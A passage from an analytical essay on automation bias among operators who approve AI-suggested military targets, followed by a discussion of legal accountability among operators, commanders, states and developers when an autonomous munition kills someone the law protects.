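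People also tend to accept what a machine suggests. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to point out a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the students without it. When it recommended something the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

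That second figure would be alarming if it held for targeting. Suppose software marks 100 people as enemy soldiers and is wrong about ten. A careful operator who catches eight of the errors leaves two wrongful attacks. An operator who follows the software as often as the students did leaves six or seven, so the approval step prevents only about a third of the mistakes. The students were in a laboratory, had no pilot training and faced no consequences for mistakes, so the real rate could be much lower. It could also be higher for someone who has slept two hours and fears that the men on the screen are about to attack.

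Training does not remove the problem. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen from their own side. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. Its crew were trained soldiers with the authority to refuse, and they had about a minute to decide, which is longer than any of the flight times in the table above.

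A little knowledge of AI may even make overtrust worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Soldiers who learn a guidance system in half an hour to a day may well be among those who know a little.

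Ukrainian pilots currently have good reason to distrust the software. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed Russian tanks that people could see. Pilots who find errors every day will keep checking. The risk that they approve suggestions without checking should grow as the software improves, because a person who has approved 500 correct suggestions in a row is unlikely to look hard at the next one. An army could test for this by inserting known errors into training missions and recording how many each operator rejects. If operators reject almost none, their approval does little to prevent mistaken strikes.

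Human approval still has some value. Even a tired operator who stops a third of wrongful attacks spares some people whom the law protects. But approval is only a step in a procedure, and armies should have to show how often it changes the result.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

If a munition kills a medic who was treating a casualty in a trench, four parties might be responsible, and the case against each depends on how autonomous the munition was.

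The operator is the obvious suspect when he steers by hand or marks the target. He committed a war crime if he recognised the medic and attacked anyway, but not if he made an honest mistake after checking as well as he could. With terminal guidance, he is responsible for the mark he placed but can hardly be blamed if the tracker shifted to someone else after the link failed, unless he knew that it often did so. With an autonomous weapon, he may only have launched it.

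Responsibility then moves to the commander who chose the area, the time and the type of target. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that autonomous weapons create no gap in accountability, because commanders always answer for the weapons they use. They can meet their duties in advance by sending the munition only where they expect no civilians. They also have to consider the wounded and those surrendering. Nasu writes that using a weapon while knowing it cannot spare them may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is a crime.

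This answer works well for the reckless commander but less well for a reasonable one. International criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge. The doctrine that holds commanders liable for crimes they should have prevented applies to crimes by their subordinates, and a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, which is difficult if the weapon had passed its review and nothing warned him about the medic.

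In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against all autonomous weapons on the ground that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He thought it unfair to blame programmers or commanders for choices they could neither predict nor control, and pointless to blame a machine. His argument is weaker when the weapon's behaviour is more predictable, as when the commander knows its error rate.

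The state is easier to hold responsible than an individual, at least in principle. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation if it violates the rules. No one has to prove what any individual was thinking. But if everyone took all feasible precautions and the software erred anyway, the state may have broken no rule and may owe the medic's family nothing. Even if the state did break a rule, there is usually no court where the family can force it to pay.

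Developers are the least likely to face consequences. A programmer who knowingly helped build a weapon for attacks on civilians could be an accomplice, but ordinary carelessness is not a war crime. Civil lawsuits are also hard to win. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. That last condition gives companies some reason to report errors they discover, but less reason to look for errors.

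The deaths in Zaporizhzhia show why the accountability gap can be smaller than it appears. Even if software picked the propane tank, a person apparently sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and someone had trained it to recognise the tanks. A prosecutor could start with those decisions, and the drone's unencrypted computer preserved some evidence of them. The case would be harder if a commander had made proper checks before sending a munition to search a trench line for soldiers, and it struck the medic, because everyone involved might have a defence. To close that gap, a state could commit in advance to investigate and pay for any wrongful death its autonomous weapons cause, even if no one was at fault. It would then have a financial reason to find out how often the weapons make mistakes.
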